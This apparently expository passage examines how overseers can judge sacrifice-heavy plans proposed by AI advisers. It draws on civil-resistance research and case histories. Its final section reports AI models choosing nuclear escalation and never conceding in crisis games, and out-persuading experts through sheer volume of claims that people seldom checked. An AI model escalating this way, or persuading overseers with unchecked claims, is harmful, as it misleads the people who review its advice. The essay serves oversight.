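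This reconciliation is a guess until the lab publishes its definition, but it shows why the overseer needs the plan's goal in writing before looking up a base rate. If the goal is "the president resigns within a year", the recent record suggests about a one in three chance of success. If it is "the country becomes a stable democracy", the chance is probably a good deal lower, perhaps one in ten. Without a written goal, an adviser who wants approval can truthfully quote the 65 percent success rate from the 1990s, and an opponent can quote the lab's figure of 90 percent defeats.

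### The dispute over the evidence

Chenoweth and Stephan claimed that nonviolent methods were one reason nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often. The success rates alone can't show this, because movements that choose nonviolence may differ in other ways, such as facing milder governments. Chenoweth and Stephan therefore ran eight regressions, which estimate the link between nonviolence and success while holding other recorded differences fixed.

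Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran all eight models and got the same estimates, but found that three of them were not statistically significant. The fullest model adjusts for campaign size, regime type, violent repression, continent and decade, among other things. Its estimate for nonviolence is 0.43 (standard error 0.68), where zero would mean no difference. The 95 percent range runs from about −0.9 to 1.8, which allows for anything from a sizeable disadvantage to a very large advantage. The book printed three stars beside this number, the usual mark of a highly significant result, but according to a footnote, the stars applied to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

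Dworschak then tested the next fullest model, which leaves out the continent and the decade. Its estimate is 0.96 with a standard error of 0.53, significant only at the 10 percent level. Dworschak checked how many overlooked failures it would take to remove that significance. The model had dropped 28 real nonviolent failures because some of their data were missing. Dworschak filled the gaps in 50 plausible ways, producing 1,400 simulated failures, and then added between one and five of these to the data, repeating each exercise 10,000 times. On average, adding one failure was enough to make the estimate lose significance at the 10 percent level.

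The extra failure is less damaging to the finding than it sounds. It makes nonviolence's advantage statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't make violence look better. The original p-value was about 0.07, already close to the 0.1 limit. The model also holds the number of participants fixed, which is questionable. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, comparing campaigns of equal size removes much of its benefit. Convergence, a magazine for organisers, also points out that the link between nonviolence and success in these data depends on size. When Dworschak removed the number of participants from the model, the estimated advantage grew and became less sensitive to missing failures, though an unmeasured difference between campaigns could still explain it.

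There are good reasons to suspect that failed nonviolent campaigns are missing from the data. A crushed armed revolt usually leaves deaths and news reports, but a peaceful movement that fizzles out may leave very little evidence. Dworschak calls this a streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought NAVCO should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version missed some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Another critic, Alexei Anisin, argues that the data also leave out many successful violent revolutions.

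The raw success rates are 51 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones. For the true rates to be equal, researchers would have to have missed about 96 nonviolent failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they recorded, assuming they missed no violent campaigns. Missed failures therefore affect the difference in raw rates much less than they affect the regression result. But the raw difference is less informative, because it doesn't account for the circumstances in which movements choose whether to fight.

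Unrecorded failures also make the base rate itself too high, which gives the overseer another reason to worry about them. If researchers missed one failed campaign for every four nonviolent campaigns they recorded, the true success rate for 1900 to 2019 would be 41 percent, not 51. The rate since 2010 probably needs less correction, because failed protests are now harder to overlook.

The argument resumed this year. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, that modest changes to the models undo the results, and that a further statistical method, meant to separate cause from coincidence, relies on implausible assumptions. They add that none of this is evidence that nonviolence backfires. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum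 and 13 pages of corrected tables. They still hold to the main claim, and Chenoweth lists a joint working paper dated 26 August 2026 titled "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

The descriptive finding is currently fairly well supported. Among recorded campaigns, nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and neither Dworschak nor Crabtree and Holbein claim that violence works better. The claim that a given movement would double its chances by disarming is much weaker. Most overseers don't need that claim, though. A union deciding whether to strike, for example, is choosing between a strike and more negotiation, and isn't considering armed struggle.

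### The 3.5 percent rule

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that governments had almost always yielded when a campaign got 3.5 percent of the population to take part at its peak. Activists have repeated the finding ever since, and after Donald Trump's second inauguration the number spread through newsletters, podcasts and protest websites. One organiser told Harvard Magazine that it had become "kind of a golden rule".

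Chenoweth is more careful and calls it a "rule of thumb". In April 2020 Chenoweth published a paper on the rule with "cautionary updates" in its title. Movements in Bahrain and Brunei passed 3.5 percent and still failed. In a large country, 3.5 percent of the population is also a huge number of people, nearly 12 million in the United States.

Reviewers like thresholds because they turn a hard judgement into a simple check, but this one can lead them to approve bad plans as well as reject good ones. A reviewer might veto a plan because it is expected to mobilise only 1 percent of the population. The rule describes what happened to campaigns that passed the threshold, and doesn't imply that smaller ones fail. Harvard Magazine describes research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggesting that pressure on well-chosen supporters of a regime can set off a cascade of defections, even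 when very few people take part.

Another reviewer might approve a plan because the adviser forecasts that 4 percent of the population will take part, but that forecast may be the least certain number in the plan. People also join movements that seem to be winning, so a huge crowd may partly result from success rather than cause it. An organiser who knows that the reviewer judges plans by crowd size can aim for one enormous march, a tactic Chenoweth thinks recent movements have overused.

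A near-perfect record is also weaker evidence when it comes from few cases. Suppose 15 campaigns had crossed the threshold and all had won. If the true chance of success were 82 percent, this would still happen about one time in twenty.

Finally, the rule concerns national campaigns with maximalist goals. A reviewer who applied it to Birmingham, a city of 340,000 people, in 1963 would have concluded that the campaign needed about 11,900 participants, but it trained just over 3,000 volunteers.

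### What the record cannot tell an overseer

NAVCO compares nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, whereas the overseer usually has to compare acting with waiting. Besides the success rate, the overseer needs to know how often people with the same grievance got what they wanted without acting, but no list of such countries exists. If a ruler has a 34 percent chance of leaving this year with a campaign and a 5 percent chance without one, the campaign adds 29 percentage points. If the ruler is old and ill, and the chance without a campaign is already 30 percent, the campaign adds only four points, while the early harm is the same.

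A failed campaign can also leave people worse off than when they started. In Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad used military force against a nonviolent movement, and the civil war that followed drove millions of people from the country. Even a successful campaign can have terrible consequences. After Ukrainians forced out President Viktor Yanukovych in 2014, Russia seized Crimea and fuelled a war in the east. The first campaign would be classed in NAVCO as a failure and the second as a success, but neither label measures how much people lost compared with waiting.

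NAVCO also has the selective labels problem, since it leaves out the campaigns that cautious leaders called off. Suppose leaders called off one campaign for each one they launched. Researchers observed a 51 percent success rate among the launched campaigns, so the rate across all proposals could be anywhere from 25.5 percent, if every abandoned campaign would have failed, to 75.5 percent, if every one would have succeeded. The observed rate therefore can't show whether the leaders who called off campaigns were right to do so or too cautious.

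NAVCO also includes only campaigns that at least 1,000 people have joined, whereas an overseer judges a plan before anyone has joined. If only half of the plans an overseer approves ever attract 1,000 people, a 34 percent success rate for campaigns means a 17 percent success rate for approved plans.

This gap is likely to be wider for plans that come from an AI. Human organisers had to persuade many people to risk their jobs or safety, and a hopeless plan would often have failed at that point. An AI can write a hundred plans in an afternoon without persuading anyone, so an overseer has no grounds for assuming that AI-written plans would succeed as often as human ones. Such plans are a realistic prospect, since Harvard Magazine reports that the Nonviolent Action Lab has been studying whether AI tools could help movements develop strategies.

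The last problem is that the odds of success may depend on the kind of goal. NAVCO leaves out the American civil rights movement because it sought reform rather than the fall of a government. Reform could be easier to win, because a government can grant it and stay in office, or harder, if a government can make a small concession and wait for the crowds to go home. A reviewer in 1963 could not have settled this with NAVCO's figures, and a company planning to withdraw its best-selling product could not use them to estimate its odds.

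*The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) is now a better source for reform campaigns. It covers 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including both reformist and maximalist campaigns, and Chenoweth and Kang note that most mass movements are reformist. The dataset records each episode's size, goals and outcome, along with any repression or defections, so an overseer can look for campaigns that resemble the plan under review. It too leaves out episodes that involved fewer than 1,000 people or lasted a week or less, and because it relies on English-language sources, it probably misses quiet failures in much of the world.

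## Telling a useful sacrifice from a useless one

A success rate of about one in three averages good plans with bad ones, so to judge one plan, the overseer has to find out what its early sacrifice achieves. One test is to ask whether the plan would still produce the gain without the sacrifice. If a company withdraws its best-selling product and most customers would have moved to the replacement anyway, it gave up the revenue for nothing.

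Civil resistance is a harder case because organisers sometimes expect the suffering itself to produce the gain. In their account, people disrupt something that the government or its supporters value, and the government represses them. The repression backfires because it outrages the public and more people join. Police, soldiers, officials or business leaders then stop cooperating, and the government concedes.

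Some plans can work without most of the chain. A strike or boycott can cost an opponent enough to force a deal even if nobody gets hurt, and a reviewer can estimate how long each side can hold out. If a union's strike fund covers six weeks and the employer has ten weeks of stock in its warehouses, the strikers will probably lose their wages for nothing, however determined they are.

### How strong each link is

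Most single nonviolent protests go unpunished, but almost every campaign meets repression at some point. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) cites research by Jonathan Pinckney in which governments repressed 12 percent of nonviolent actions and over 70 percent of violent or mixed ones. If each nonviolent action carried a separate 12 percent risk, a campaign of ten would meet repression at least once 72 percent of the time. The online magazine Waging Nonviolence, summarising an article by Chenoweth, reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have met some lethal violence, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. A forecast of no deaths in a nonviolent campaign therefore needs a very good reason.

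However, a government that understands backfire can choose methods that cause less outrage, as Laurie Pritchett had worked out in Albany by 1962. Waging Nonviolence (2018) lists pepper spray, surveillance, threats, and efforts to stigmatise or divide a movement. In Russia, Tertytchnaya found that protesters had more trouble winning support when the authorities had refused them a permit.

The evidence that repression brings out more protesters is mixed. Zeineddine (2025), in *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions*, reviews research in which repression sometimes increased protest, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference. The effect may depend on the method. Castro (2024), in *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, found that arrests and beatings were associated with more protest in Chile in 2019, while rubber bullets were associated with less. *Repression and Dissent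 in Moments of Uncertainty* used surveys that followed the same Zimbabweans through the 2018 election. Local repression made opposition supporters and people without a party more willing to protest, even though they thought protest had become riskier. But the surveys measured intentions, which people don't always act on.

Preparation seems to help. Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), in *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, examined extreme government violence against unarmed protesters between 1989 and 2011. The violence was more likely to increase protest and lead security forces to defect when a campaign organisation already existed. Campaigns with their own print or online media were more likely to see both wider protest at home and consequences abroad. Organised movements may have other advantages too, but an overseer can at least check whether a campaign has an organisation and its own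 media before anyone gets hurt.

Who the public sees being hurt also matters. *The Effect of Protesters’ Gender on Public Reactions to Protests and Protest Repression* (Naunov, 2025) describes a survey experiment in which participants thought protests with many women were less violent and less deserving of repression than protests dominated by men. Participants were harsher on women who openly defied traditional roles, such as feminists.

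East Timor illustrates how little suffering achieves by itself. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its war against the armed resistance had killed nearly a third of the population, with little response from Western governments. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili and killed more than 200 people. The death toll was a tiny fraction of the earlier one, but a British film-maker recorded the shooting, and in 1992 the US Congress cut funding for training Indonesia's military. Brian Martin points out that Western journalists had not witnessed the earlier atrocities. Even then, the Timorese did not get a vote on independence until 1999, after Indonesia's dictator had fallen.

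Chenoweth and Stephan's 2008 article, which first published their findings, is the most direct test of the later links. They predicted that violent repression would help nonviolent campaigns succeed, but found no significant effect. The test was weak because 234 of the 267 campaigns had faced a violent crackdown, leaving only 33 for comparison. They also estimated that, under a crackdown, nonviolent campaigns were over six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. This supports staying nonviolent if repression comes, but it doesn't show that inviting repression helps a campaign.

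Defections had a far larger estimated effect. When security forces stopped obeying orders on a large scale, the odds that a nonviolent campaign would succeed rather than fail were about 46 times higher. That number is unsuitable for forecasting because it comes from 94 campaigns, and the researchers counted defections right up to the end, when soldiers may be abandoning a government they already expect to fall. Nonviolence had no significant effect on whether security forces defected. About 48 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns won without mass defections, so a loyal army is a serious obstacle but doesn't always defeat a campaign.

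Even a defection may not lead to the concession protesters wanted. Two years after Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall, it removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, and mass killings of Morsi's supporters followed.

A chain can also sound more convincing than it should. If an adviser thinks each of five necessary links is 80 percent likely to hold once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has only about a 33 percent chance of holding. The overseer should ask for a probability for each link and for evidence that someone can check before the plan begins.

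| Link | What a reviewer can check beforehand |
|---|---|
| Disruption | Who loses money or control each day, and how long each side can hold out |
| Repression | What this opponent did last time, and whether fines or refused permits would be enough |
| Public reaction | Whether reporters or the movement's own media can record what happens |
| Wider participation | Which groups have promised to join after a crackdown, and how many members they have |
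| Defection | Where police and soldiers come from, whether they have fired on crowds before, and who could replace them |
| Concession | Who has the power to grant it, and what the defectors want for themselves |

### The Salt March, 1930

In January 1930 the Indian National Congress, the main movement against British rule, publicly committed itself to complete independence. Its leaders let Mohandas Gandhi choose the method, and he decided to break the salt laws. The government controlled salt production and taxed salt, which brought in about 8 percent of its tax revenue. Several colleagues thought the target far too small. Vallabhbhai Patel preferred a refusal to pay land tax, and Jawaharlal Nehru struggled to see what salt had to do with independence. The viceroy, Lord Irwin, told London that he was not losing sleep over the plan.

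The plan was better than it looked, for reasons anyone could have checked in February. Everybody ate salt, so the tax affected Hindus and Muslims, rich and poor. Anyone on the coast could break the law with a pan of seawater. The government would look cruel if it arrested people for making salt and weak if it ignored them. On 6 April, after a march of about 240 miles to the sea, Gandhi picked up a lump of salty mud. Irwin feared the reaction to an arrest and left him free for another month.

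Gandhi's record gave a reviewer a better reason for caution. In 1922 he had called off a national campaign after a crowd killed 22 policemen. The protesters' discipline could fail again, and riots did break out in several cities in 1930.

On 21 May, with Gandhi in jail, about 2,500 volunteers advanced in columns on the government's salt works at Dharasana. Police beat them to the ground with steel-tipped clubs, and the volunteers did not raise their arms to protect themselves. The American reporter Webb Miller counted 320 injured people in a makeshift hospital and two dead. More than a thousand newspapers carried his account.

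Whether the volunteers' injuries were useless depends on the purpose of the protest. They never captured the salt works, but their injuries showed people abroad how Britain kept control of India. That happened only because Miller, a reporter, was there. Nobody could have counted on his presence in February, although the organisers could have planned to bring reporters.

The rest of the chain only partly held. The government jailed more than 60,000 people that year, so participation spread. In April two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against a crowd in Peshawar, but other units stayed loyal. Indian merchants who had lost trade wanted a settlement, and the British needed Congress at their talks on a new constitution.

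Gandhi and Irwin signed a pact in March 1931. The government agreed to release prisoners who had not committed violence and to let people in coastal areas make salt for their own use. Congress suspended the campaign and agreed to join the talks in London. The salt tax and British rule remained, and Irwin refused an inquiry into police violence. The talks failed that autumn, and in 1932 the next viceroy suppressed a renewed campaign.

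By 1931 the campaign had forced the government to bargain with Congress as a serious opponent, which was much less than independence. Independence came in 1947, after a world war that had greatly weakened Britain, and it is unclear how much the Salt March hastened it. Even so, both Irwin and Gandhi's own colleagues had underestimated the plan. They judged the salt protest by the size of the tax, when they should have asked how many people could join in and how the government could respond.

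### Bahrain, 2011

Protesters in Bahrain, a small Gulf monarchy, began demanding political reform on 14 February 2011 and camped at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital. Before dawn on 17 February, police cleared the camp and killed four people. The repression backfired, and within a week more than 100,000 people had marched in a country with about 570,000 citizens. The crown prince withdrew the troops and offered talks.

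About 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived in Bahrain on 14 March. They mostly guarded important sites, while Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout two days later. A commission of inquiry appointed by the king later counted 35 deaths up to mid-April, 2,929 arrests under emergency rule and more than 4,000 people dismissed from their jobs. The king kept his throne and the opposition won no real share of power.

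Waging Nonviolence attributes the defeat to severe repression. That is partly true, but repression in February had made the movement bigger. The movement failed because it did not get the security forces to defect, and there were early signs that it wouldn't. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the ruling family and most of the army and police were Sunni, and many officers had come from abroad. Soldiers had already shown they would obey orders by firing on marchers on 18 February. A causeway also connects Bahrain to Saudi Arabia, whose rulers had obvious reasons to keep a neighbouring monarchy in place.

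The date and size of the intervention were much harder to foresee. The opposition did not accept the crown prince's offer. Its largest party wanted guarantees first, and smaller groups called for a republic. Holding out for more was a reasonable choice at the time, even if it looks like a mistake now, since the crowds were still large and the crown prince might not have been able to keep his promises. But a reviewer who had asked in late February which units were likely to disobey would have heard no good answer, and could have pressed the organisers to negotiate while they were strong.

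### Syria, 2011

Protests began in the southern Syrian city of Deraa in March 2011, and Bashar al-Assad's government responded with arrests, torture and gunfire. Perkoski and Chenoweth cite counts of 2,019 people killed between March and August, while the movement was mainly nonviolent. Another 3,144 died in the next five months, and 8,195 in the first half of 2012, when both sides were mostly using arms. Monthly deaths rose from under 400 to well over 1,000. This fits the view that taking up arms made the killing worse, but the government might have escalated anyway.

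In *You say you want a revolution*, Chenoweth (2012) recalls giving a forecast that September to a meeting in the Danish parliament. It put the uprising's chance of removing Assad at nearly 60 percent if the uprising stayed nonviolent and security forces kept defecting, and at 30 percent if it turned violent. A Syrian exile in the audience, who wanted foreign weapons and military help, called this view naive.

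The forecast was better than most political advice because it had numbers and conditions. But an overseer also needed to know how likely the conditions were. If there was a 25 percent chance that both would hold and the uprising would otherwise turn violent, the overall chance of success was

$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.375,$$

or about 38 percent. The forecast also left out the possibility of a disciplined movement facing a loyal army, which had just happened in Bahrain. And neither percentage measured how many people would die if the uprising failed.

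Defections continued, but in a way that helped turn the uprising into a war. Soldiers mostly fled individually or in small groups, and in July 2011 some of them announced the Free Syrian Army. Chenoweth and Stephan had counted only large-scale breakdowns in obedience, such as whole units refusing to fire. A soldier who deserts with a rifle and shoots at his old unit instead gives the rest of the army a reason to stick together.

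Some of the danger was clear from the start. In 1982 Assad's father had crushed an uprising in the city of Hama by killing thousands of people. Assad's relatives and other members of the Alawite religious minority commanded the most important military units. Perkoski and Chenoweth also point to the government's long dependence on the army and its discrimination against Kurds and others. But protesters had just removed the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt within weeks. Expert judgment was not much help either. Chenoweth recalls that days before protest spread to Syria, a leading scholar of the country insisted it never would.

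In early 2011 nobody could have known how long the war would last or how far Iran and Russia would go to save Assad. An armed offensive overthrew him in December 2024, after hundreds of thousands of deaths. Syria therefore can't be used as proof that arms never remove a dictator, but the outcome doesn't show that the exile was right, since he wasn't recommending 13 years of war.

A reviewer in March 2011 could have supported small protests for local reform and still refused to support a national attempt to overthrow Assad. By August the plan had changed so much that it needed a new review, as the children's march in Birmingham did.

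### The risk of mass killing

Perkoski and Chenoweth define a mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 1,000 civilians by a government or forces it directs, in one sustained event. They studied 308 maximalist uprisings between 1955 and 2013.

| Main method of the uprising | Uprisings | With a mass killing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 173 | 40 | 23% |
| Violent | 135 | 92 | 68% |

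The contrast favors nonviolent movements, but the 23 percent matters more to an overseer who isn't considering armed revolt. At that rate, 100 approved campaigns would include about 23 mass killings. Counting quiet failures that went unrecorded would lower the figure, to about 18 percent if researchers missed one campaign for every four they recorded. The study also can't show how often governments kill on this scale when nobody rises against them. Bahrain's movement was defeated with deaths far below the threshold, so a low risk of mass killing doesn't mean a low risk of defeat.

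Milder governments could again explain part of the gap. Perkoski and Chenoweth adjusted for the type of government, the movement's goals and other conditions, and still found that nonviolent uprisings faced about a third of the risk that violent ones did. They say they cannot fully rule out this explanation, and they warn against reading their results as proof of causation.

They also fitted their models to data from 1970 to 1999 and checked the predictions against data from 2000 to 2013. The most useful predictor was a mass killing by the same country in the previous five years. Military or party-based dictatorship, discrimination against a group and an attempt to overthrow the government also predicted higher risk.

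Two of their findings concern things that organisers can influence. A mass killing was nearly 25 times likelier when a foreign state gave material support only to the movement. This must refer to the odds, because 25 times a 23 percent risk would be more than 100 percent. At face value, such support would raise a 23 percent risk to nearly 90 percent. When a nonviolent movement won over members of the armed forces, the odds fell by as much as 88 percent, which would reduce a 23 percent risk to about 3 or 4 percent. Both figures probably exaggerate how much organisers can change the risk. Foreign governments may step in because a massacre already looks likely, and soldiers may defect more readily from leaders who would not have ordered one anyway.

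The study's text links recent coup attempts with more mass killing, but its ranking of predictors links them with less. Later work supports the text. *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* (Chesler and Verdeja, 2025) tested seven possible triggers, including violent and nonviolent protest, across all countries from 1989 to 2017. Government defeats in battle and coups were the strongest, especially in autocracies and unstable countries. This supports keeping a movement unarmed, but it is also a reason to worry about a plan made in the hope that the generals will take over.

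General ratings of a country's risk are less useful for deciding on a veto than they seem. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group that worked for the US government, reported in PITF (2016) that its models missed few mass killings but raised many false alarms, because dangerous countries stay dangerous for years. A low rating should therefore reassure an overseer more than a high one should alarm them. In 2000, Serbia had been through almost a decade of wars, and its ruler had a record of killing civilians. But the student movement Otpor had spent years trying to win over the police, who then held their fire in Belgrade. An overseer who vetoed every plan in a high-risk country would have stopped Otpor's too.

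### Is backfire only a story told afterwards?

A sceptic could say that backfire can be used to explain any result. Supporters can say that the suffering was necessary if their campaign wins, and that the marchers weren't disciplined enough or too few people were watching if it loses. It is easy to write histories of Dharasana and Birmingham this way, and an AI adviser could defend any plan that hurts people with the same story.

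People can count participants and defections, and forecast both. Before a campaign starts, the adviser could give a 60 percent chance that the first protest after a violent crackdown will be larger than the last one before it, and a 20 percent chance that at least one police unit will refuse an order within two months. If the crowds shrink and the police obey, the theory has failed in this case, however much people suffered.

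Researchers can do something similar by studying crackdowns in general, including those followed by defeat. Chenoweth and Stephan tested whether repression helped campaigns succeed, and their own prediction failed. Researchers can therefore test backfire, contrary to the sceptic's claim, but the results so far give little support to a plan that relies on repression alone.

Measuring it is still difficult because a movement that is growing quickly when police attack it might have kept growing anyway. The Zimbabwe study dealt with this by comparing how attitudes changed among people who were and weren't exposed to repression, but a reviewer following one campaign has no such comparison group. A reviewer who tracked only attendance would have thought the plans in both Bahrain and Syria were working, because crowds grew after the first killings. The behaviour of the security forces was a better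 guide, so a useful forecast would specify which units the organisers expect to disobey and what disobeying would look like.

### Signs to look for

Each of these signs should move the overseer's estimate up or down from the base rate. None of them should decide the matter alone.

Signs that favour approval:

- **The disruption hurts someone who can concede, even if nobody is beaten.** A boycott or strike can work this way, and a reviewer can estimate its effect in advance.
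- **The opponent loses by cracking down and also by holding back.** Irwin faced this choice over salt.
- **An organisation and its own media already exist.** Sutton and colleagues found that repression was more likely to backfire against campaigns that had them.
- **The police or soldiers have ties to the participants, and organisers are already talking to them.** Otpor did this in Serbia, and defections had the largest estimated effect in Chenoweth and Stephan's analysis.
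- **The adviser has forecast attendance and defections after the first crackdown, and has named a level at which to stop.** Otherwise nobody can tell backfire from plain defeat.

Signs that favour a veto:

- **The gain depends on brutality, and the opponent has learned restraint.** Pritchett beat the Albany marchers this way, and Russian officials can weaken a protest by refusing a permit.
- **The security forces have few ties to the protesters and have already fired on them, or a neighbour can send reinforcements.** All of this was true in Bahrain before the final crackdown.
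- **The government has carried out a mass killing in the past five years.** This was the best single predictor in Perkoski and Chenoweth's study.
- **The plan relies on money or weapons from a foreign state.** Mass killings were far more common where movements had such support, although the support may not have caused them.
- **Defectors are likely to start fighting, and the organisers have no way to stop them.** In Syria, this helped to turn a protest movement into one side of a civil war.
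- **The adviser treats every new injury as progress.** The suffering in East Timor before 1980 was far greater than in the Dili massacre, and it moved Western governments much less.

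## How good the AI's strategic advice is, and how well it persuades

An overseer can ask an AI adviser how likely each step of a plan is to work, but the estimates are only as good as the adviser's judgement. An AI model may be only a few months old, so it may not have the kind of track record that people can usually check for a human strategist. The overseer therefore needs to know how good the model's advice tends to be and how easily it could persuade people to approve a bad plan.

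### What tests of AI strategy have found

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the model had chosen.

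| Step reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of Payne's games, but Payne's paper reports that both sides did so in 95 percent of games and at least one side did in every game. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

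Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. This may matter more to an overseer than the nuclear figures. A concession is one example of a plan that accepts an early loss for a possible later gain, in this case a calmer opponent. The overseer can't approve a concession if the adviser doesn't propose one.

The rules explain part of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so players had little to gain by conceding. The tournament also had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

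Panda and Reddie are right that games between models provide data about models and can't show how human leaders would behave. But an overseer deciding whether to trust a model wants data about the model. Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the training data, which is more worrying. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, and the private meetings where officials express doubts seldom reach the training data. Business writing probably has a similar slant, since bold bets make better books when they pay off.

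GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. With so few games, chance alone would produce a swing in wins at least that large about 6 percent of the time, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the change in nuclear use.

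Payne attributes GPT-5.2's greater aggression under deadlines mainly to how the problem was framed, but concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. A deadline also changes the problem itself, because a side that is losing on the last turn gains nothing by waiting, so some of the aggression may have been sensible. Even so, an overseer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it the most cautious of the three models.

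The models' caveats offered little protection. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Forecasts were often close to opponents' actual moves, but some failed at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack. It still forecast another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked on that turn.

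The Colonel Blotto game, a standard problem in game theory, tests how well a player can outguess an opponent when dividing limited resources. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. A candidate who splits the trips evenly, making about 11 to each state, loses easily to a rival who makes 12 trips to each of eight states and four to the ninth. That rival loses to someone who gives up two states and makes 14 trips to each of the others. No division beats all the rest, so a good player has to guess what others will do.

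In the final tournament, 207 human strategies and 207 from AI models all played one another. Humans took the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. Concentrating on five states while keeping a few trips for the rest worked well. About half of the human strategies did this, but fewer than a fifth of the models' strategies concentrated on five states.

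The averages understate how well the best models did, because several of the 26 models were small and weak. Based on the published scores, the average human strategy earned about 238 of a possible 413 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, and three other models did clearly better than the average human. So by late 2025 the strongest models could beat a typical volunteer, though the winning human scored 357. Today's models are probably better.

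Blotto is a one-move game, so it can't test patience, but the models' strategies were easier to predict than the humans', with 43 percent of the models' numbers ending in the digit 1. Predictability is also a weakness in longer plans, because a competitor that can ask the same model what a company should do may be able to prepare for the plan before the company approves it.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment that measured what these games can't, which is what happens when people act on AI advice in their own affairs. Researchers gave a randomly chosen group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant based on GPT-4. They found no clear average effect on revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing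 well may have gained more than 15 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5 percent, which is easy to miss because small-business profits vary so much.

The two groups chose to follow different advice, though they didn't seem to differ in what they asked or in the advice they received. The same adviser can therefore help one overseer and harm another, and a model's good results elsewhere may partly reflect the judgement of the people who used it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better model might give struggling owners fewer bad suggestions to pick from. But some of its advice would still suit only certain businesses, so owners would still have to choose which suggestions to follow.

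### A good plan and a good case for it

The evidence that AI can argue well is much stronger than the evidence that it can plan well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid each of them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

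In an experiment with real donations to Save the Children, the AI also raised giving by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers from a company that had worked for the charity.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared, though by then the debaters had also been coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

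An overseer can limit the adviser to one page and to as many factual claims as somebody has time to check. This will stop a bad plan from winning by sheer volume, though the claims may still be false. Waiting before deciding also helps. In the experiment, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Few overseers can wait that long, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect fades within a week.

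These participants were survey volunteers with no responsibility for the policies they discussed, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An overseer with expert staff and a few weeks to decide should be harder to persuade, and an adviser asked for a neutral assessment may argue less forcefully. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

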